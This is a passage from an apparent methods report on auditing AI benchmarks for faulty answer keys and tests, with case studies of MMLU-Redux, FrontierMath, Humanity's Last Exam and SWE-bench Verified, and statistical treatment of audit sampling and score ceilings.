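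Truong and colleagues had reviewers check the 50 most suspect items in each of nine benchmarks, and in the best case 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. This figure isn't directly comparable with Land and Bikel's 95% because it is the highest of nine results, the verdicts came from people, and ambiguous questions and grader faults counted as successes. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, where an earlier revision had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, each of the three signals missed some faults that the others found. The reviewer also found 16 faults that the earlier revision had missed, so recall measured against the 88 is only approximate.

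The method's weak point is its assumption that all items test a single ability. A sound item that tests a separate skill can correlate negatively with the rest, for example if the models that are good at algebra happen to be poor at law. Pooling unrelated subjects is therefore likely to produce more false alarms than analyzing each subject separately.

Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used on their ten test sets, works from a single classifier's predicted probabilities. The classifier must not have trained on the examples it judges. For each class, the method averages the probability that the classifier gives to that class across all the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for cats and 0.6 for lynxes, and a picture labelled "cat" gets a probability of 0.3 for cat and 0.65 for lynx. Only the lynx probability reaches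 its threshold, so the method counts the picture as probably a mislabelled lynx. A single threshold of 0.7 for every class would have missed it, because the classifier rarely gives lynx a probability that high.

This works well when thousands of examples share the same few labels. It is harder to apply to exam questions, because option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next. That is one reason audits of language-model benchmarks tend to rely on the answers of many models.

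### Why benchmarks built from failures collect wrong labels

When models have nearly solved a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the items that models still get wrong. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, had to stump the leading models of the time. This filter also selects items with wrong answer keys, which is why wrong labels in *Hard or Mislabeled?* were more common among the images that all 66 classifiers missed (61%) than among all ImageNet validation images (11.1%).

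The paper's formula for this is

θ = π*c*/*f*

Here θ is the share of wrong labels among the items that survive the filter, π is the share in the original set, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled items that survive, and *f* is the share of all items that survive. (These letters had different meanings in the item response model.) On ImageNet, human relabelling determined whether the labels of 48,912 images were right and found about 5,410 wrong, so π is 11.1%. The filter keeps the 1,833 images that all 66 classifiers missed, so *f* is 3.7%. About 1,120 of these have wrong labels, which is 21% of the 5,410, so *c* is 21%. θ is therefore 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375, or 61%.

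By the same count, every classifier failed on only 1.6% of the correctly labelled images. Mislabelled images were about 13 times as likely to have every classifier fail on them.

The formula is only bookkeeping, and it can't predict θ unless *c* is known. Guo, the paper's author, found that on ImageNet *c* depends on *f* in a regular way. As a filter becomes stricter, the share of wrongly labelled images that survive falls more slowly than the share of all images. For filters that require several models to fail, the fitted curve is roughly

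θ ≈ 1.48π / *f*^0.42

so each halving of *f* multiplies the share of wrong labels by about 1.34. The builders of ImageNet-D, a set of generated images, kept those that four models failed. Applied to ImageNet's own images, this rule lets 10.8% through, and the curve predicts that about 42% of them have wrong labels. The measured share is 41.4%. For filters made from two families of models that had no part in the fit, the average error was 2.4 percentage points.

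The curve does worse away from these conditions. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of images collected in the same way, it predicted that 46% of the images all 66 classifiers missed would be mislabelled, but human relabelling found 67%. It also underestimated the share of wrong labels under the strictest filters on CIFAR-10. Only 0.8% of all CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, but 7 of the 13 images that passed one of these filters were mislabelled. The CIFAR-10 classifiers rarely fail on a correctly labelled image, so a strict enough filter leaves mostly mislabelled ones.

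For a filter modelled on ImageNet-A's, the curve predicted 60.4%, but the measured figure was 24.1%. That filter lets the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so fewer images survive. This makes the filter look strict, but it doesn't single out wrong labels any better. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the prediction was within 4 points of the measured figure. For a new set of images, Guo advises checking a sample of the survivors and refitting the curve. Builders of text benchmarks have even more reason to do so, because the curve was fitted only to images.

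A benchmark built from items that models fail can still be good. AdVQA collected image questions that models had answered wrongly, and its official answers were disputed less often than those of VQA v2 (10.5% against 19.2%), probably because its builders also removed questions that annotators judged invalid. Guo selected the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed. A separate group of 36 models got 78% of these wrong, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. On the 444 images that, according to two independent relabellings, had the correct label and showed nothing else, the same models still got 56% wrong.

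### Choosing how far down the list to check

A filter that keeps the items models fail also detects wrong labels, and the formula applies to any such detector. θ is its precision, *c* its recall and *f* the share of items that reviewers have to read. The filter with 66 classifiers has a recall of 21%, so a team that relabelled only the images it keeps would leave about four fifths of ImageNet's wrong labels uncorrected. Ranking the images by the average probability that the classifiers assigned to the label, and taking the same number from the bottom, gave a similar precision of 58%.

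With a ranked list, reviewers can lower the cutoff to find more faults, but they will also read more sound items. Land and Bikel's Δℓ was positive for 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or a matter of taste. The share was 92.7% in the top half of that list, so it was about 69% in the bottom half. The 69% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to read the bottom half. Among the items with a negative Δℓ, the share was 3%.

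About 18,300 items had a negative Δℓ, and a fault rate of three per cent implies roughly 550 further faults among them, compared with about 710 in the flagged list. So even with 114 models, the list contains only a little over half of the faults that GPT-5.4 recognised. If a specialist needs ten minutes per item, reading the flagged list takes about 150 hours, or 12 minutes for each fault found. Reading the rest takes about 3,000 hours, or five and a half hours for each fault.

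A team repairing a benchmark can reasonably stop when the yield drops, but a team estimating the ceiling has to account for the 550. It doesn't have to find them all, because it can estimate how many there are from a random sample of the unflagged items.

The number and variety of models also matter. When Land and Bikel cut their panel from 114 models to 57, precision in the top 100 fell only from 98% to 97%. With 15 models it was 85%, and with seven it was 71%, slightly worse than the 75% from counting objections, so a team with so few models gains nothing from fitting curves. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models from one developer tend to make the same mistakes. The twelve models from three companies did well on MMLU, but they are a narrow panel by that standard.

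A model can do the first reading to save specialists' time. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, along with the answer keys and some sample responses. About 30 of the questions were invalid, nearly all because of the grader, and 98% of o1's objections were correct. But school mathematics is easy for such a model. On questions near the limit of what models know, the reviewing model is likely to make the same mistakes that caused the questions to be flagged.

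The easiest option is to delete every flagged item without reading any, but this biases scores upwards. Suppose a model is marked wrong on 50 items in a test of 1,000, and 40 of those items are flagged. On 30 of the flagged items the key is wrong and the model is right. The other ten are tricky questions that the model and its peers got wrong. Correcting the 30 keys gives a score of 98.0%. Deleting all 40 items gives 950 out of 960, or 99.0%, which makes the model's error rate look about half as large as it really is.

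## Estimating the share of faulty items by expert audit

To estimate a ceiling, experts have to check a random sample of items as well as the flagged ones.

The team first writes down what counts as a faulty item. Experts who read a few hundred items will find harmless misprints, bad worked solutions attached to correct answers, questions with two defensible answers, and clearly wrong answer keys. Only faults that can affect scoring count towards the ceiling. A bad worked solution doesn't count, because graders compare only final answers.

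The team then draws a random sample and gives each item to at least two experts, who answer it without seeing the key or any model's answer. An expert who sees the key first may check only whether it looks reasonable, and can repeat the question writer's mistake. If the experts differ from the key or from each other, they compare arguments and sources, and a third expert decides. The team records items that remain unsettled as a separate category.

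If *k* of *n* sampled items are faulty, the estimated share is *p* = *k*/*n*. A common choice for its 95% interval is Wilson's formula, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 16 faulty items in 200, this gives the range of 5.0% to 12.6% used earlier. Narrowing it to about two percentage points on either side would take about 700 items. The formula overstates the uncertainty when the sample covers much of a small test. If experts check 200 items out of 350, only 150 remain unknown, and the standard error shrinks by about a third. An audit can also find no faults in a test that has some. If 3% of the items in a large test were faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain no faulty items about 5% of the time.

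### Sampling the unflagged items

Auditing only the flagged items does not give the share of faulty items in the whole test. Suppose a test has 2,000 items and a flagging method picks out 150. Experts check all 150 and find 105 faulty. They also check a random sample of 200 from the other 1,850 and find 8 faulty, or 4%.

| Group | Items | Checked | Found faulty | Estimated faults in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
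| Flagged | 150 | 150 | 105 | 105 |
| Unflagged | 1,850 | 200 | 8 | 74 |
| Whole test | 2,000 | 350 | 113 | 179 (9.0%) |

Without the unflagged sample, the team would know of 105 faults, or 5.3% of the test, and would miss 41% of the estimated total. If it instead reported the 70% fault rate among flagged items as the rate for the whole test, it would overestimate the rate by a much larger margin.

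Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged items. Eight faults in a sample of 200 are compatible with a fault rate between 2.0% and 7.7%, or 38 to 142 faults among all the unflagged items. The share for the whole test therefore lies between about 7.1% and 12.4%, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. A plain random sample of 350 items would have a slightly larger standard error of 1.4 points, but it would find only about 31 faults to repair instead of 113.

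A team that wants only the rate should therefore check fewer flagged items. If the experts checked a random half of them and used the time saved to check 75 more unflagged ones, the standard error would fall to about 1.05 points.

### MMLU-Redux

Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, without a flagging step. Their annotators worked through a fixed series of checks and traced questions to their original source where they could. They asked whether the question was clear, then whether the options were, then how many options were correct, and finally whether the correct option was the one in the key. A failed check puts the question into one of five categories:

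- bad question clarity, such as a reference to an earlier question that is missing
- bad options clarity, often because software split one option into two
- no correct answer
- multiple correct answers
- wrong ground truth, meaning that the key marks the wrong option

More than 9% of the sampled questions had a fault, but the estimate for all of MMLU is 6.49%. Both figures can be right because the sample gives every subject equal weight, while MMLU has many more questions in some subjects than in others. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions in one subject, 3% of them faulty, and 100 in another, 15% of them faulty. About 9% of the questions in equal samples from the two would be faulty, but the rate for the whole test is 45 out of 1,100, or 4.1%. The gap between MMLU's two figures means its smaller subjects tend to have higher rates of faulty questions.

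Virology had the highest share of faulty questions of any subject, at 57%. About a third of its questions had a wrong key and about one in seven was unclear. In one question, the answer marked as the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks is to send European and American army teams to West Africa. Many of the mis-keyed questions are easy, and Gema and colleagues suspect the errors arose when someone extracted the questions from a textbook. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for the virology rate runs from about 47% to 66% at its widest.

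That interval doesn't cover disagreement among annotators. Three annotators rechecked five subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a question was faulty at all, kappa was 1.0 for formal logic, 0.95 for college chemistry, 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. If two annotators each find fault with 57% of virology questions, they would agree by chance 51% of the time, so a kappa of 0.67 means they agree on about 84% of the questions and differ on roughly one in six.

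The effects on rankings within single subjects are less certain than the error rates. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the virology questions and first on the sound ones, but only about 43 questions were sound, so each was worth more than two percentage points. GPT-4's reported drop in human sexuality, from 0.91 on all the questions to 0.43 on the sound ones, can't be right. Even if GPT-4 got full marks on the faulty questions, at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty, far more than in virology.

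### FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how far a random expert audit can underestimate the share of faulty items when the experts miss faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed this set of original mathematics problems with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviews of a random subsample then found errors in about 1 problem in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024).

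In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that version 2, released on 12 June 2026 after a human review, corrected or removed 42% of the problems.

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected | Problems left |
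|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The increase from a third to 42% could mean that the human reviewers found faults the AI had missed, or that they fixed errors too minor to call fatal.

Sampling error in the early subsample can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. If 42% of the problems were faulty and reviewers recognised every fault, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem less than once in 3,000 tries. Some of the gap may reflect changes in the benchmark, because Epoch AI added problems after the first estimate, including all of Tier 4. But if the early problems were as faulty as the later ones, the second reviewers noticed only about one fault in eight. An audit measures the share of items in which reviewers detect a fault, and the interval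 around that share accounts only for sampling error.

Reviewers probably missed so many errors partly because re-solving a problem can take days, so they are tempted to follow the author's solution and look for a wrong step. That doesn't work well when the problem as written differs from the one the author had in mind. Epoch AI found such a case among its public examples, where several models had answered the misstated problem correctly and been marked wrong.

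The design of the answers also made faults hard to see. To prevent lucky guesses, the benchmark uses problems whose answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. A slip anywhere in the derivation then produces another large number that looks just as plausible. Models couldn't help reviewers much in 2024 either, because none of the six that Besiroglu and colleagues tested could solve more than 2% of the problems. When models fail on nearly everything, their disagreement with an answer key is little evidence that the key is wrong. By 2026, models solved enough problems that their disagreements with the key were worth checking.

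An audit team can measure this weakness by changing the answer keys of, say, 40 sound items and mixing them into the sample without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers catch 30, their detection rate is about 75%, and a measured fault rate of 9% suggests a true rate of about 12%. Planted mistakes may be easier to catch than natural ones, in which case even the adjusted figure is too low.

#### What the corrections do to FrontierMath scores

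Faults on this scale change how older scores should be read. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a score of 38% for Gemini 3 Pro on the original Tiers 1–3. If correct answers to a third of the problems had been marked wrong, and the model was equally good at all the problems, its true accuracy would have been about 57%. If the same were true of all 43% of the problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, it would have been 66%. These figures are rough because some corrections may not have affected any answer, and the faulty problems may have been easier or harder than the rest.

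Two earlier corrections to Tier 4 changed the results of individual models. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two faults in the tier, where each of the 48 private problems is worth 2.1 points. One was in a problem's grader, so the team could regrade saved answers, and found that five OpenAI entries had solved the problem: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at its medium, high and extra-high reasoning settings. The other was in a problem's statement, so models had to attempt the corrected version, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at the high setting solved it.

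GPT-5.2 therefore got credit for both problems at the high setting but for only one at the extra-high setting. A difference of one problem can reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Epoch AI reran the corrected problem only for models that had scored above 10%, which saved money but gave weaker models no chance to gain the point. This probably made little difference, since most of the stronger models failed the corrected problem.

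### Humanity's Last Exam

Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to fully verify the answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers, explains that many questions were too specialised to check, so reviewers focused on whether the questions met the guidelines. The organisers relied on a bug bounty after release to find the main errors.

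Requiring questions to stump leading models also favoured those with wrong answer keys. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 logged attempts. If each attempt was a separate question and those with wrong keys always passed, the filter raised their share more than fivefold, from 3% to about 16%, for example. The real factor is probably lower, since writers could revise and resubmit questions, and human review came afterwards. A $500,000 prize pool gave writers a reason to look for questions that models failed.

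FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI tools to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The organisers themselves estimate that 15.4% of the whole public set is faulty. They hired students from leading US universities to solve 200 sampled questions in full. The auditors, the question's author and the organisers then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers used the results to remove or revise similar questions elsewhere, then audited another 200. If the estimate rests on that second sample alone, its 95% interval is about 11% to 21%. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions,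 with several experts per question, found disagreement on about 18%. Counting every question to which even one expert objected raised this to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

The organisers argue that single reviewers wrongly flag too many questions as faulty. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the evidence that confirmed the answer key, such as a decades-old paper. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, and outside reviewers rejected them because no source stated the answer outright. Other questions draw on the writers' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm.

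These are good reasons to hear the author's side, though authors also have an interest in defending their questions. The point about unpublished experiments matters more for the answer key's reputation than for the ceiling. If the answer depends on a result that is unpublished and can't be derived, even a perfect system may have to guess, so the item lowers the ceiling even though its key is correct.

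*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar problem in physics. Its close review of 99 questions, done to select sound ones for a study of model reasoning, found 16 with an incorrect or unphysical answer. The questions were text-only and required several steps of reasoning, so the 16% isn't an estimate for physics as a whole. The true share may be higher even among these questions, because the researchers later dropped another 11, some of them ill-posed or inconsistent.

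*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest re-examination and covers all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged the question, answer and worked solution separately. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For those that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

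Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but fewer than 73% were faulty, because many revisions changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores. The share with a revised question or answer can be estimated from the published results. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full text-only set and 38.04 points on the items with a revised question or answer. If all the gain came from those items, they make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation rounds to 26% for five of the seven models in the results table.

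| Audit | Questions | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, as reported by The Decoder | Chemistry and biology | Answer wrong or misleading according to the literature | about 29% |
| Organisers | Whole public set, by sample | Disagreement left after discussion | 15.4% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement left after discussion | about 18% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert objects | 25% |
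| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 selected physics questions | Answer incorrect or unphysical | 16% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions | Question or answer revised (derived from scores) | about 26% |

### Counting disputed items

Much of the spread in that table may come from how each audit treats disputed items. Suppose 15% of a test's items are faulty, and each reviewer, working independently, catches 80% of the faulty items but also objects to 5% of the sound ones. With two reviewers, the estimated faulty share is 22.7% if one objection is enough to count an item as faulty, and 9.8% if both must object. Under the one-objection rule, adding a third reviewer would raise the estimate to 27.0%, even though the test hasn't changed.

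It can be hard to tell a faulty answer from a defensible one, as one question that Zhai and colleagues corrected shows. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having one model draft text and another accept or reject each piece. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because drafting and checking use different routines on the graphics chip and produce slightly different numbers. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is right for the algorithm, but an engineer could defend the original as a description of real hardware.

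To estimate the ceiling, an analyst needs to know what share of the points a perfect system would earn on disputed items, which is rarely zero. In the organisers' figures for biology, chemistry and health, 18% of items are classed as wrong, and another 7% are disputed because an objection to them didn't survive discussion. Assuming a perfect system earns no points on the wrong items, the ceiling is 82% if the disputed items are all sound, 78.5% if the system earns half the points on them, and 75% if it earns none. Publishing the wrong and disputed shares separately lets readers choose their own assumption.

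### Repairing or deleting

Once experts have confirmed a fault, the team can repair the item or delete it. Repairing an answer key or a grader takes little work if the models' answers are on file, since the team only has to score them again. Changing the question creates a new item that every model has to answer. Repairs can also introduce new mistakes, so a random sample of the repaired items needs its own blind check.

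Deleting a faulty item avoids the risk of a bad repair, but it changes what the test measures. In FrontierMath, Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, or 14% of that tier's problems, but only 5 of the 128 faulty problems in the easier tiers. Research-level problems are probably harder to fix, and if so, deleting the ones that can't be fixed tends to make a test easier.

Dropping the uncertain questions also changes the mix of subjects. Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle most answers. In engineering, the humanities and other subjects outside the sciences, about two thirds to three quarters of the questions that failed the first check remained uncertain. A score on the 1,811 accepted and revised questions would therefore depend more on mathematics and less on the humanities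 than a score on the original test. Keeping the 689 uncertain questions preserves the mix but leaves the ceiling unknown by up to 28 points.

Deleting or repairing items also means that new scores are not comparable with older ones. A regularly updated version of Humanity's Last Exam, HLE-Rolling, is planned for when models reach the noise ceiling of the original. A higher score on a later version may come from a better model or from the repairs, and only running the same model on both versions can separate the two.

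### When the ranked models help correct the key

Models are now such useful reviewers that few teams will audit a hard benchmark without them. A model that helps with the audit and is then ranked on the benchmark can gain an advantage even when every correction is right. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 free-response items, 80 have wrong keys, and models A and B each answer 80% of all items correctly and make their mistakes independently. The team reviews only the items where A disagrees with the key, and replaces the key whenever experts confirm A's answer.

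Model A is right on 64 of the 80 wrongly keyed items, so the experts correct those 64 keys and A gains a point for each. Model B is right on about 51 of those 64 items and about 13 of the 16 that A got wrong, but the experts don't correct the keys for those 16, so B gets no credit for them. Ignoring chance matches, A now scores 80.0% and B 78.7%, though the two models are equally good.

Mistaken corrections to the key widen the gap. Model A also disagrees with the key on 184 sound items that it answered wrongly. If the experts accept A's arguments on a tenth of these, A gains about 18 undeserved points, and B loses a point on each of the roughly 15 items that it had answered correctly. The scores become 81.8% and 77.2%, a gap of 4.6 percentage points, which would be enough to decide the ranking on many leaderboards.

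The advantage can also extend to other models from A's developer. A related problem can arise when a team keeps only the items its tools could confirm. FutureHouse, for example, released a vetted subset of the Humanity's Last Exam questions it had reviewed. Questions supported by published literature may suit systems that search the literature, as FutureHouse's own agents do.

Zhai and colleagues include members of Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model Qwen3-Max is in the ranking. They used several leading models to check questions and propose repairs. There is no sign that this favoured Qwen3-Max, whose score rose by 8.2 points, slightly below the average gain of 9.0. The order of the seven models in the results table stayed the same, except that the new scores broke a tie.

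The results do not rule out a bias towards models in general. All seven models scored between 43% and 52% on the items with a revised question or answer. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on these items but, by the arithmetic above, only about 24% on the rest of the test. The revised items may have been easy all along and passed the original filter only because their keys were wrong. Alternatively, model-assisted repairs may have moved some keys towards answers that models tend to give. Neither explains why Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on the revised items and the rest of the test.

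The models' confidence doesn't settle whether the revised answers are right. On the revised items, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 63 to 28 on the paper's scale, and Zhai and colleagues take such improvements as a sign that the revisions worked. But the gap would also shrink if the key had moved towards the models' confident answers, whether or not those answers were right. A better test would be to give a random sample of the revised questions to experts who haven't seen the old key, the new key or any model's answer, and count how often they arrive at the new key's answer.

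Teams can reduce the bias by reviewing items with models they don't intend to rank, or by drawing objections from many developers' models and giving each the same weight. They can also show experts the answer key and the competing answers in random order, without saying where each came from. The random sample of unflagged items helps detect any remaining bias, because no model helped choose it. If model B's objections prove right in that sample much more often than model A's, the correction process has probably favoured A.

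## Auditing coding tasks that are graded by tests

Many programs can solve the same coding task, so benchmarks run tests on the model's code instead of comparing it to an answer key. An auditor therefore has to check whether the tests accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one.

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its tasks from public Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025) describe the procedure in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from just before a developer dealt with it, and has to change the code. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other already passes and should keep passing, which catches fixes that break something else. The model earns the point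 only if every test passes.

The developer who made the original fix usually wrote the tests to check that one fix. Some tests are too strict because they require a detail, such as a particular function name, that a correct solution doesn't need. Others test behaviour that the task description never mentions, so the prompt is underspecified. Both kinds of test reject correct solutions, which lowers the ceiling. Low-coverage tests skip part of the requested behaviour, so an incomplete fix can pass. This raises the scores of weaker systems but doesn't change a perfect system's score.

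### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In 2025 Brand and Denain estimated that 5–10% of these were still faulty. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading entries had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 unsolved tasks gives a fault rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two entries had solved gives 10%.

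OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The published percentages imply that 49 tasks had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for behaviour missing from the description, and 7 had other faults.

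In the task pylint-4551, the model has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developer's fix added a function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The task description doesn't mention this function, so a solution that reads type hints correctly but uses another name fails with an import error. The task sympy-18199 has tests that are too broad. The original fix resolved three reports about a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, and the tests cover all three, but the model is shown only the one about a missing root of zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed this problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

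The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If their tests reject every correct solution and the other 418 tasks are sound, the ceiling is 83.6%. The true ceiling could be higher, since OpenAI calls the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and a perfect system would pass the ones that are only difficult. It could also be lower, because the engineers did not check a random sample of the remaining 362 tasks. o3 solved those tasks consistently, so their tests accept some solutions, but the tests may reject other correct ones.

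An audit of failures also can't find incorrect work that passed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its review of 150 failed attempts by agents that operate a computer.

### Scores above the estimated ceiling

When OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, just below the implied ceiling. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and risks. That score is an average over five trials and equals 469.5 of the 500 tasks. Even if the model passed all 418 tasks outside the faulty group, it must have passed an average of at least 51.5 of the 82 faulty ones, or 63%. A table in R&D World (2026) gives 95.5% for the later Claude Mythos 5, which implies that it passed at least 59 of the 82 faulty tasks.

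So 83.6% is not the maximum score, though it could be close to the ceiling if the extra points came from memorised fixes. Low-coverage tests on the other 418 tasks can't explain the extra points, since a model that passed all 418 would score only 83.6%.

There is good evidence that models have memorised some of the fixes. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task, varying the prompts over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one human fix exactly from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced word for word a comment from another fix. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that Django, the web framework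 in question, might have added this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who had used that version could have known this without seeing the benchmark.

Anthropic checked its own results for memorisation. A Claude-based auditor compared every patch (the model's code changes) with the human fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it. Anthropic then rescored the models without the tasks above a cutoff probability, and repeated this for every possible cutoff. Its reference cutoff removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement, though it also saw signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks.

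That analysis compares two models and doesn't settle whether 93.9% is above the ceiling. Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed roughly the same at different cutoffs, so it was probably about 94% on the tasks that remained. If the filter removed 15% of SWE-bench Verified, or 75 tasks, all 75 could be among the 82 faulty ones. The ceiling on the remaining tasks would then be 418 out of 425, or 98%, and memorisation could explain the whole excess. If the filter removed only 8%, or 40 tasks, at least 42 faulty ones would remain. The ceiling would then be at most 418 out of 460, or 91%, and a pass rate of 94% would need another explanation.

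The model may instead have guessed what the tests required. The pylint test imports `get_annotation` on the same line as the function `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the project's naming habits might well choose the right name. OpenAI accepts that some models might do this. A stronger model would probably guess better, and a fix that goes beyond the report might also pass an overly broad test.

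The auditors may also have called some difficult tasks impossible. In its later audit of a similar benchmark, OpenAI notes that reading nearby code and the project's conventions can often resolve an apparent ambiguity. An engineer reviewing a task may do less of this than an agent working on it for an hour. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's fault rate, because METR didn't choose the patches at random and the maintainers also rejected patches for poor style. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for the share of tasks with a wrongly rejected patch also extends to about 18%.

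Each of the three explanations is probably true of some tasks. Data on the 82 individual tasks could show how many each one accounts for, which the published totals can't.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Memorised fixes | Patches copy arbitrary details of the human fix, and the model passes far fewer equally strict tasks built from private code |
| Good guesses | Programmers and models that have never seen the fix choose the required names about as often |
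| Auditors' mistakes | Engineers who see only the description and the code pass the tests, with solutions that differ from the human fix |

Researchers need the auditors' verdict on each task, every model's pass rate on it over repeated trials, and the patches themselves to make these comparisons. Even separate scores for the 82 faulty tasks and the other 418 would help. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) similarly proposes that all coding leaderboards publish audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

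A model might also look up the human fix during the test, but this is easier to prevent. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the fix, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Tests that accept incorrect work

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for faults that raise scores. A language model wrote new tests for code that is relevant to the human fix but that the existing tests never run. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added a test to catch each one that passed. The researchers ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests, and 2,184 (20%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

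Strengthening the tests can make them too strict. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found that their new tests for 53 of them depended on details of the human fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 20% figure. Excluding the new tests for those 53 tasks lowers the figure to 15%.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a patch is wrong or a test is too broad. The task django-10973 asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first, but the original test tries only a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new test uses a password of another type, and all 25 fail. But the task description, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so the new test might itself be too broad by OpenAI's definition.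 *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a clearer case, django-11276, where a patch can change one function, omit a necessary change to another that depends on it, and still pass because no test runs the second function.

Other estimates of the share of passing patches that are incorrect are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies, which put it at 12.75% for one agent and an average of 7.8% for three others. An earlier test-generation tool rejected only 1% of the same 11,041 patches. These differences partly reflect how thoroughly each team checked, as with expert audits of answer keys.

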